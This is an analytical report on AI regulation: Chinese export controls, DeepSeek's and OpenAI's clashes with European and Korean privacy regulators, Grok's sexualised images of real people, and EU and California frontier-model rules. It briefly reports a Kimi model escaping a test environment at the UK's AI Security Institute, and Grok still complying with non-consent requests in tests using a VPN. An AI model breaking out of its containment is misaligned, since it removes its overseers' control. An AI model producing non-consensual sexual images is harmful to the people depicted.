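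The most specific legal pressure came on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls. The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at tasks such as running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would also require a licence to export a frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. Under the draft, a developer that publicly released the weights of a very capable hacking model could break the law.

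The draft is more lenient towards other open models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that it promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI, and exempts technology already in the public domain. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A documented process like DeepSeek's could help a company persuade officials to license its weights.

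Under the part of the plan that took effect immediately, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them, including sales of ownership and licences to foreign users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model than a physical good. The registration requirement is binding and took effect before DeepSeek published its policy, but it does not require developers to test for biological risks or set up an ethics committee.

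DeepSeek's competitors were changing too. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and had two outside groups review the model's risks. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. This might reflect concern about safety, but Alibaba also sells cloud services and earns more when customers can't run a model elsewhere. Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of an earlier Qwen model, and Alibaba later released the weights of a newer one.

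Moonshot's precautions are easier to date. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the ministries published their draft, but it had to filter the training data before or during training, so it must have started before the draft was public. Moonshot may have acted on its own concerns, or it may have known that rules were coming. It had also had a recent warning when, as Ding and Anderson report, its Kimi K3 model broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

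In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Such attacks give a developer reasons to act even if no law changes, because they harm people and may drive away customers.

### What the change shows about the earlier silence

China is not known to have repealed any rule against publishing such a policy before DeepSeek released its own. The rule changes of 2026, on AI agents in May and on exports in October, added duties and did not lift a ban on disclosure. Published law is therefore very unlikely to have prevented DeepSeek from disclosing how it handles extreme risks. The company could probably have issued a similar document in 2025, when it was reportedly already running tests.

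Unwritten pressure is harder to rule out. Officials may have discouraged such disclosures in 2025 and welcomed them by late 2026, after their own documents had begun to discuss loss of control. Several Chinese companies also became more open or more cautious between August and December, and a common cause would explain that timing better than each company changing its mind independently. That cause could have been government pressure, but it could also have been that all of these companies were building more capable agents and reading about the same cyberattacks.

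The policy is weaker evidence about what DeepSeek values now. It covers biological and chemical harm and manipulation as well as hacking, self-copying and the other abilities on the ministries' list, which suggests a broader purpose than complying with the expected export controls. But European law and China's own framework could account for the wider scope, and DeepSeek gives up much less by writing a policy than by withholding a valuable model.

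DeepSeek could profit from withholding a model's weights. Inc. Russia notes that business customers might become more dependent on the company's cloud service if they could no longer download its strongest models. A decision to keep weights private could therefore reflect either safety concerns or commercial interest, as it could for Alibaba. Limiting the dangerous abilities of the hosted version as well would be stronger evidence of concern for safety, because DeepSeek has no such commercial motive to do so.

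Dated drafts of the policy would help most in establishing why DeepSeek adopted it. If DeepSeek was already writing it in the spring, the framework and the export proposal can't have started the process, though the company may have expected both. Correspondence with the European Commission or with Chinese regulators could show whether either had asked for a policy. If several other Chinese developers publish near-identical policies within a few months, official encouragement becomes the more likely explanation, whereas if DeepSeek remains alone in its approach, it probably made its own choice.

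The final export rules will allow a before-and-after comparison. If the ministries drop or soften the controls and DeepSeek still keeps its tests and approvals, fear of the controls was not the main reason for its policy. The first L2 or L3 model will be a more direct test, because DeepSeek will have to decide whether to delay a release while competitors release their models. Its statement for that model should also show whether the company is now willing to publish results that make it look bad.

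## Data-protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and gave DeepSeek a similar order in 2025. Both orders relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so one can compare the two companies under the same law. South Korea's regulator also acted against DeepSeek in 2025, which allows a comparison of DeepSeek's conduct under two different laws.

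### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. According to DataGuidance's *Italy*, the order cited five GDPR articles. They cover the basic principles of data processing, the need for a legal basis, children's consent, what companies must tell people, and the duty to design products with privacy in mind.

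OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI wrote on 6 and 7 April offering to cooperate and asking the regulator to lift the order.

The Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for the service's return. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. OpenAI had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. New users in Italy had to declare that they were adults. The Garante set later deadlines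 for a public information campaign (15 May) and a working age-verification system (30 September).

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added an information page for users and non-users, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* (Privacy Laws & Business) adds that a new form let all European users keep their chats out of training. OpenAI made these changes within a month, so it could probably have made them before the launch.

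In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. It accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and giving people too little information. It also said OpenAI had not verified users' ages or run the campaign due in May 2023. If those last two accusations are right, OpenAI acted quickly on the conditions for resuming service in Italy but neglected some of the Garante's other demands. OpenAI contested the decision, and no court has ruled on whether the accusations are true.

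The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had no power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its formal case but before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The judge held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

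Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that Ireland can punish conduct from before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland can't, perhaps nobody can. They warn that other foreign developers could escape pending fines in the same way. OpenAI probably didn't plan this in response to the Italian order, since it incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days earlier. When PPC Land reported on the case in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, but no appeal is publicly known.

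### DeepSeek's answer to the Garante

On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from an Italian consumer organisation, the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it stored the data. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, but replied the next day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the company said it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR.

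The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked for people who had already registered. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened a fuller investigation. Among other breaches, it cited DeepSeek's failure to cooperate, its English-only privacy policy and its lack of a representative in the EU.

DeepSeek's legal argument had some basis. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, but merely having a website that Europeans can reach does not bring a company under the law. DeepSeek did not advertise in Italy, and its site had no Italian version. The app fits the argument less well, because DeepSeek had offered it in Italian app stores until the regulator asked questions.

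OpenAI had raised a similar objection in its own appeal. One of its ten grounds was that the Garante had misapplied the same territorial rule and had not justified applying the GDPR to OpenAI from ChatGPT's launch. The court did not rule on that ground. OpenAI made this argument after changing its service, whereas DeepSeek disputed how far European law applied to it instead of answering the regulator's questions.

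The Garante also treated storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security article, which its 2023 order against OpenAI had not cited. D'Ottavio quotes a member of the authority's board who described data protection in China as "subordinated to state control". Approval may therefore have been harder for DeepSeek to get than for OpenAI. But that can't explain DeepSeek's reply, which it sent before the Garante made this finding.

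DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator. In April 2025 the competition authority, AGCM, opened a case about the company's weak warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered warnings and terms of use in Italian, which would be its first country-specific version of the site (AGCM, 2025). AGCM accepted the offer in December 2025. *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (AGCM, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had added the warnings by April 2026 and that Mistral had made similar commitments.

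These changes took little effort, and AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, so they are weak evidence of how DeepSeek treats personal data. But they undermine its claim that it was not in the Italian market. AGCM officials chatted with the service in Italian on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order. No known published decision has lifted that order.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

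In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek withdrew its app from the country's app stores in mid-February 2025 on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). According to the PIPC, DeepSeek had acknowledged that its consideration of Korean privacy law was "somewhat lacking" (Fortune, 2025).

In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. The full text of users' prompts went to one of these companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. An official said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had not informed users or asked permission. The table lists the main changes described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled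 user information* (2025).

| Practice | Before the PIPC intervened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts to Volcano Engine | Whole prompts | DeepSeek stopped on 10 April |
| Training on users' prompts | No way to opt out | Opt-out from 17 March |
| Privacy policy | In Chinese and English, with required details missing | Revised on 28 March, with a Korean version promised |
| Recording how people type | Listed in the policy | DeepSeek removed the clause and said it had never collected the data |
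| Users under 14 | No safeguards | Age checks |

The PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish its policy in Korean. The app returned on 28 April with a Korean policy that let users refuse transfers abroad. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, the company had only partly accepted the recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but that does not necessarily mean DeepSeek carried out every recommendation.

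The PIPC has taken similar action against a non-Chinese company, the Korean payments firm Kakao Pay. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that the PIPC ruled that Kakao Pay had illegally transferred data to China, and used the breach to justify ordering the deletion of a model.

DeepSeek's refusal to explain itself to the Garante, Italy's data-protection regulator, looks like a choice. The company rejected Italy's authority and accepted South Korea's less than three weeks apart, under the same Chinese laws, and it gave the PIPC, South Korea's regulator, documents about its overseas data transfers. Chinese law may have made it harder to answer foreign regulators, since companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies, but the Garante had asked about DeepSeek's practices, not for users' data.

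Conceding the point in Italy would have exposed DeepSeek to more legal risk. The GDPR applies across the EU, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and a company without an EU establishment can face every national regulator separately. Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek. The company had answered the Garante within a day, at the height of its sudden fame, and may also have had better legal advice by mid-February.

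### What governments can demand

Regulators worry about data stored in China partly because of what the Chinese state can demand. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Both laws refer to legal procedures, and lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law alone obliges a company to hand over.

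American companies also have to hand over data. Police can use subpoenas, court orders and warrants, and a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, makes clear that these can reach data an American company stores abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government has been able to make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The main difference from China is that American companies can challenge demands in court and publish figures on how many they receive, although gag orders and national security rules limit what they can reveal.

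There is more public evidence of American officials obtaining chatbot data than of Chinese officials doing so. A warrant that became public in 2025 ordered OpenAI to give investigators information about a ChatGPT user in a child abuse case. American courts can also make a company keep data. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September. It is not publicly known whether intelligence agencies have used Section 702 to obtain chatbot conversations.

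A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance system, but offered no public evidence. China's foreign ministry says that the government never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not rule out requests for DeepSeek's data under laws that require cooperation. The lack of documented cases does not show that there have been none, because Chinese law requires secrecy and DeepSeek does not publish a count of requests.

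### What DeepSeek can change

DeepSeek cannot exempt itself from Chinese intelligence law, and moving its servers abroad would not solve the problem while staff in China could still open the files. TikTok, for example, stores European users' data outside China, but in May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined it €530 million, mostly because employees in China could access the data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data were adequately protected from Chinese law. TikTok appealed.

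Storage abroad could still help if DeepSeek also prevented staff in China from reading the data. That would be expensive for a company that told AGCM it had no offices outside China, so storing data in China is partly a matter of cost. DeepSeek could more cheaply limit what the state can obtain from it by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, although Chinese law requires it to keep some network logs for at least six months.

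DeepSeek also decides whom to share data with and what to tell users. It told the PIPC that it had sent prompts to Volcano Engine to improve the service and its security, and did not claim that any law required this. According to Forrester's *Oops! It Did It Again*, DeepSeek's early 2025 privacy policy let the company share data with public authorities at its own discretion. DeepSeek could have promised to share only what the law compelled. Chinese law explains why users can't be sure the state won't read their chats, but not why DeepSeek sent whole prompts to another company without telling users.

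### Running the model elsewhere

People who download a DeepSeek model and run it on their own machines send no prompts to DeepSeek, so neither the company nor the Chinese state can obtain their chats from its servers. The PIPC's chairman took a similar view of open models in general. He called their use "something to be encouraged" but added that the authorities should watch for security problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"*.

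DeepSeek's largest models need costly servers, so many people use a copy that another company hosts. The privacy risk then depends on that company and the laws that apply to it. A US host, for example, can receive a US warrant.

A local copy of DeepSeek's model still has its political censorship, weak refusals and vulnerability to agent hijacking. Running the model locally protects users' privacy best, but it also prevents DeepSeek from monitoring how it is used, including whether someone is planning a cyberattack.

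### Whether data law hinders misuse monitoring

In principle, the GDPR could limit the scanning of chats for misuse, because it requires a legal basis for processing personal data and forbids companies from keeping the data longer than they need it.

The Italian and South Korean cases contain no clear example of this happening. The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT concerned training, transparency and children, and did not forbid OpenAI from checking chats for abuse. The nearest example comes from South Korea, where DeepSeek gave security as one reason for sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The PIPC replied that security did not require sending entire prompts. It objected to how much DeepSeek shared with another company, but did not tell DeepSeek to stop monitoring its own service.

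In both countries, regulators also pushed for safety measures that the companies had not taken. The Garante demanded age checks from OpenAI, and during the PIPC's inquiry DeepSeek added age checks and fixed several security flaws. OpenAI has continued to serve customers in the EU and to publish reports on users it banned for misuse.

European privacy law has interrupted safety monitoring in another industry, online messaging. In December 2020, EU confidentiality rules began to cover private messages sent over the internet, with no exception for scanning them for child abuse images. Facebook switched off its scanning in the EU. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of these images, said reports from the EU fell by 58 percent over the next 18 weeks. The rules created a real legal risk, but Google and Microsoft, which were subject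 to the same rules, said they would keep scanning. The EU adopted a temporary exemption in 2021.

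## Grok's sexualised images and country-by-country blocking

In January 2026, after its users had spent weeks getting the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the social network X announced a policy of blocking some of these images only where they were illegal. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI). DeepSeek had also treated countries differently, in its dealings with the Italian and South Korean regulators, but it never described this as a policy.

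### How many images Grok made

xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, with a "spicy mode" for adult material, according to Semafor's *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026). On X, people could ask Grok to alter someone's photograph, and it posted the result in public. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood to 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

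The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Using AI to help sort them, it classed 12,995, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates are compatible, since the newspaper's covers fewer days and only women.

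CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. That figure implies the sample contained only about 100 such images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" affects the 3 million figure much more than sampling error does. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the images probably showed people who had consented or did not exist. But even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

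### What X and xAI changed

X blamed users in its first official response. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and announced no change to Grok, according to TagTeam's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. The companies then added limits in stages.

| Date (2026) | Limit | Where it applied |
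|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could get images from Grok by replying to it on X | Worldwide |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| 14 January | Grok on X would no longer generate images of real people in revealing clothing | Where such images are illegal |
| By October | The standalone Grok service would no longer make or show pornographic images | The UK |

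The first limit had large gaps. TechSpot (2026) reported that free users could still edit images through X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the app. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) adds that the standalone Grok app remained free to use.

News reports often treated the two limits of 14 January as one. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described the editing block as local. But X's statement, which DW quotes, applied the editing block to all users and the "geoblock" only to generating images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* draws the same distinction.

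The worldwide block is good evidence that the earlier lack of a safeguard was a choice. X announced it two weeks after the flood of sexualised images began, so xAI could probably have built it before launching the feature. The geoblock also suggests that leaving out other countries was a choice. If X could refuse to generate an image for someone in Britain, it could refuse the same request elsewhere, and no known law required it to produce such images anywhere. A broad filter would also have stopped harmless pictures and might have annoyed subscribers, but whether to accept those drawbacks was the company's decision.

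### What governments did

Southeast Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 January, and the Philippines announced its own block on 15 January. Malaysia's regulators judged X's new measures incomplete, and its communications minister said access would return once X stopped Grok from generating sexualised images, according to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026). OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) reports that some governments lifted their bans after Grok gained more safeguards. Indian authorities also looked into the images, according to Semafor, but did not join the early bans.

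In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the regulator can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In France, prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to cover the images, Fortune (2026) reported. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January.

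California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on 14 January for possible breaches of state law. He called the "avalanche" of images "shocking", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool otherwise kept running in the United States "with limited government intervention".

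Too much happened in the same week to attribute X's announcement of 14 January to one government. Britain was also preparing to bring into force a new offence of creating such images. But many of the relevant rules were older. X's duties in Britain to prevent and remove illegal content had applied since March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X added its main limits only after governments had begun to investigate or block Grok, which suggests that it responded more to the threat of enforcement than to the written rules.

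### Whether the blocks worked

The research group AI Forensics found that about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10 percent, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of this fall must have come before X announced its technical blocks late on 14 January. xAI may already have been adding filters, or charging for images may have driven away the people who made most of them.

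The limits worked badly outside X's public posts. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) could still edit images on X without paying. *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear that morning.

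Journalists ran two more careful checks later in the month. On 26 January CBS News tested Grok on a picture of one of its reporters, with the reporter's consent. Grok still complied on a device in the UK, and also when a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, made the device appear to be in Belgium or the United States. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reports that Grok complied both in the standalone app and for verified users on X.

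Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the UK submitted photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round, which began on 14 January, and for 29 of 43 in the second, on 27 and 28 January. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, which could easily be chance with so few requests. Some of the requests that didn't produce sexualised images returned error messages or pictures of the wrong person. Grok replied in only seven cases that the request was inappropriate, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

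These results weaken the same-company comparison. X had promised different treatment in different countries, but CBS got the same result in all three places it tried, including Britain, where TechSpot says the geoblock applied. The VPN results are less certain than the British one, because X may have other ways to tell where a user is. X also did not make clear at first which countries the geoblock covered. The announcement is good evidence of the policy X was willing to adopt, but testers did not find that Grok was safer where the law was stricter.

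A clearer difference between countries emerged by October 2026. Ofcom reported that, after discussions with the regulator, SpaceXAI had stopped people with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images with standalone Grok. It had also stopped the service's companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These limits were meant to protect children, and a developer can reasonably offer lawful pornography to adults elsewhere. They are therefore weaker evidence of xAI's priorities than a local block on images of people who have not consented.

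Ofcom has no clear power over standalone Grok because British law does not fully cover chatbots. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the investigation into X, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Yet Ofcom says that around the time the investigation opened, and after Ofcom had contacted it, the company also blocked standalone Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing. The tests by CBS and Reuters suggest that this block came later or worked poorly. Still, the company gave way to a regulator that could not easily punish it, perhaps because it expected the law to change or wanted to limit the scandal.

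### Other American image tools

Reuters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Their developers and xAI are all American companies subject to the same federal law, so xAI evidently could have refused too without breaking it.

Reuters requested images that American law may well leave to the developer's judgement, where differences between companies reveal the most about their priorities. It did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the Take It Down Act, a federal law against non-consensual intimate images, might cover. The test doesn't show how well the other tools would resist a jailbreak.

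xAI's weaker safeguards were probably not due to a lack of money, since the company was reportedly worth more than $200 billion. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents suggest the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If the staffing figure is right, it is direct evidence that xAI gave this work little priority.

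### xAI's explanation and the case for looser defaults

Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* reports that Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that its "operating principle" is to obey the laws of "the given country or state". That amounts to adopting each country's legal minimum as company policy. Musk did not claim that any law had prevented xAI from adding safeguards. He said "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produced unexpected results and that the company fixed these immediately. But the Reuters reporters used ordinary requests, most of which still worked two weeks later. xAI answered both Reuters and CBS with a stock message accusing the media of lying.

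Musk has also called efforts to stop such images an "excuse for censorship", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he defended Grok's adult setting by comparing it to American R-rated films, which can include some nudity. In March he made the R rating the general standard for Grok's image tool, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* (2026).

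A reasonable argument for looser defaults is that adults may lawfully make erotic art and mock public figures, and a filter strict enough to stop most abuse will also block some of that. Countries also disagree about what is obscene, so a company that applied the strictest rule everywhere would let one government decide what people in other countries can create. On this view, the person who misuses an image tool is to blame, as with photo-editing software.

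This argument works well for invented characters and for people who agree to appear, as actors in an R-rated film do, but poorly for the images that caused the scandal, because the people in those photographs had not consented. X itself professed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity in a statement on 14 January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation*. A belief in free expression therefore can't fully explain why Grok lacked a safeguard against something X said it forbade.

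### The risk missing from X's reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should have made X consider this risk in advance, because it requires very large online platforms to identify, assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Vergnolle studied the three annual reports X has produced under this law and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as "low risk".

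The platform writes the first assessment of its own risks and decides which features to include. X could therefore leave Grok out, and nobody corrected the omission before the scandal. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The Commission seems to take a narrower view, since a spokesperson told CBS that the DSA applies to Grok within X but not to the standalone app.

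The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X may also have had to send the Commission a separate risk report before adding it, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can enforce the DSA against X, and fined it €120 million in December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. But by early December 2026, more than ten months after opening the Grok case, it had not announced an outcome. Vergnolle notes that the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the law less strictly. Ofcom had not reached a finding by mid-October.

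### The EU ban on nudification tools

Some members of the European Parliament decided to regulate the technology directly. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped design the new ban, said the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. The EU added the ban to its AI Act through amendments published in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December.

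The ban covers AI systems designed to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that it also covers general-purpose image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The second part matters most for Grok, which has many other uses. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the DSA's duty to assess risks, the ban applies to the AI system itself, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving the system out of a report.

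Enforcement began slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta that day what they were doing about nudification apps. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

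One day is too short a time to judge a law, and large developers may have added safeguards before the deadline. But a website that stayed online that day was operating much as it had before the ban. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed new rules as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. A good test of the ban will be whether Grok now refuses such requests in countries where a regulator is ready and in countries that have not appointed one.

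Even full enforcement of EU and British law would not require safeguards for people elsewhere. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that developers can still export systems prohibited within the EU. Ofcom says British law also does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. SpaceXAI could therefore comply with both laws and still let Grok make these images wherever no law forbids them.

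## EU and California rules on frontier developers

Mistral placed last in the AI Safety Index although it is based in the EU, which has the most demanding general law on AI. The result is less surprising given what the law required by then, and of whom.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

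The extra duties require the developer to attack its own model to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Releasing a model under an open licence removes some paperwork for ordinary models, but not for those with systemic risk, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

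A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers who don't sign. The code's safety chapter asks developers to write a safety framework, set measurable limits on acceptable risk, and base release decisions on those limits. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists four risks that developers must always consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Developers must also send the AI Office a report on each model. They don't have to publish most of this material. A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework but has to publish only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

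The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the EU can also bar a company from its market.

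The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act banned nudification tools but otherwise mainly delayed rules for AI in sensitive uses such as credit scoring, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. They did not change the systemic-risk duties.

The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned missing summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

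### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies much more on publication than the EU rules do. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and give employees an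 anonymous way to raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 mostly makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. It does not set a level of danger at which a release becomes illegal.

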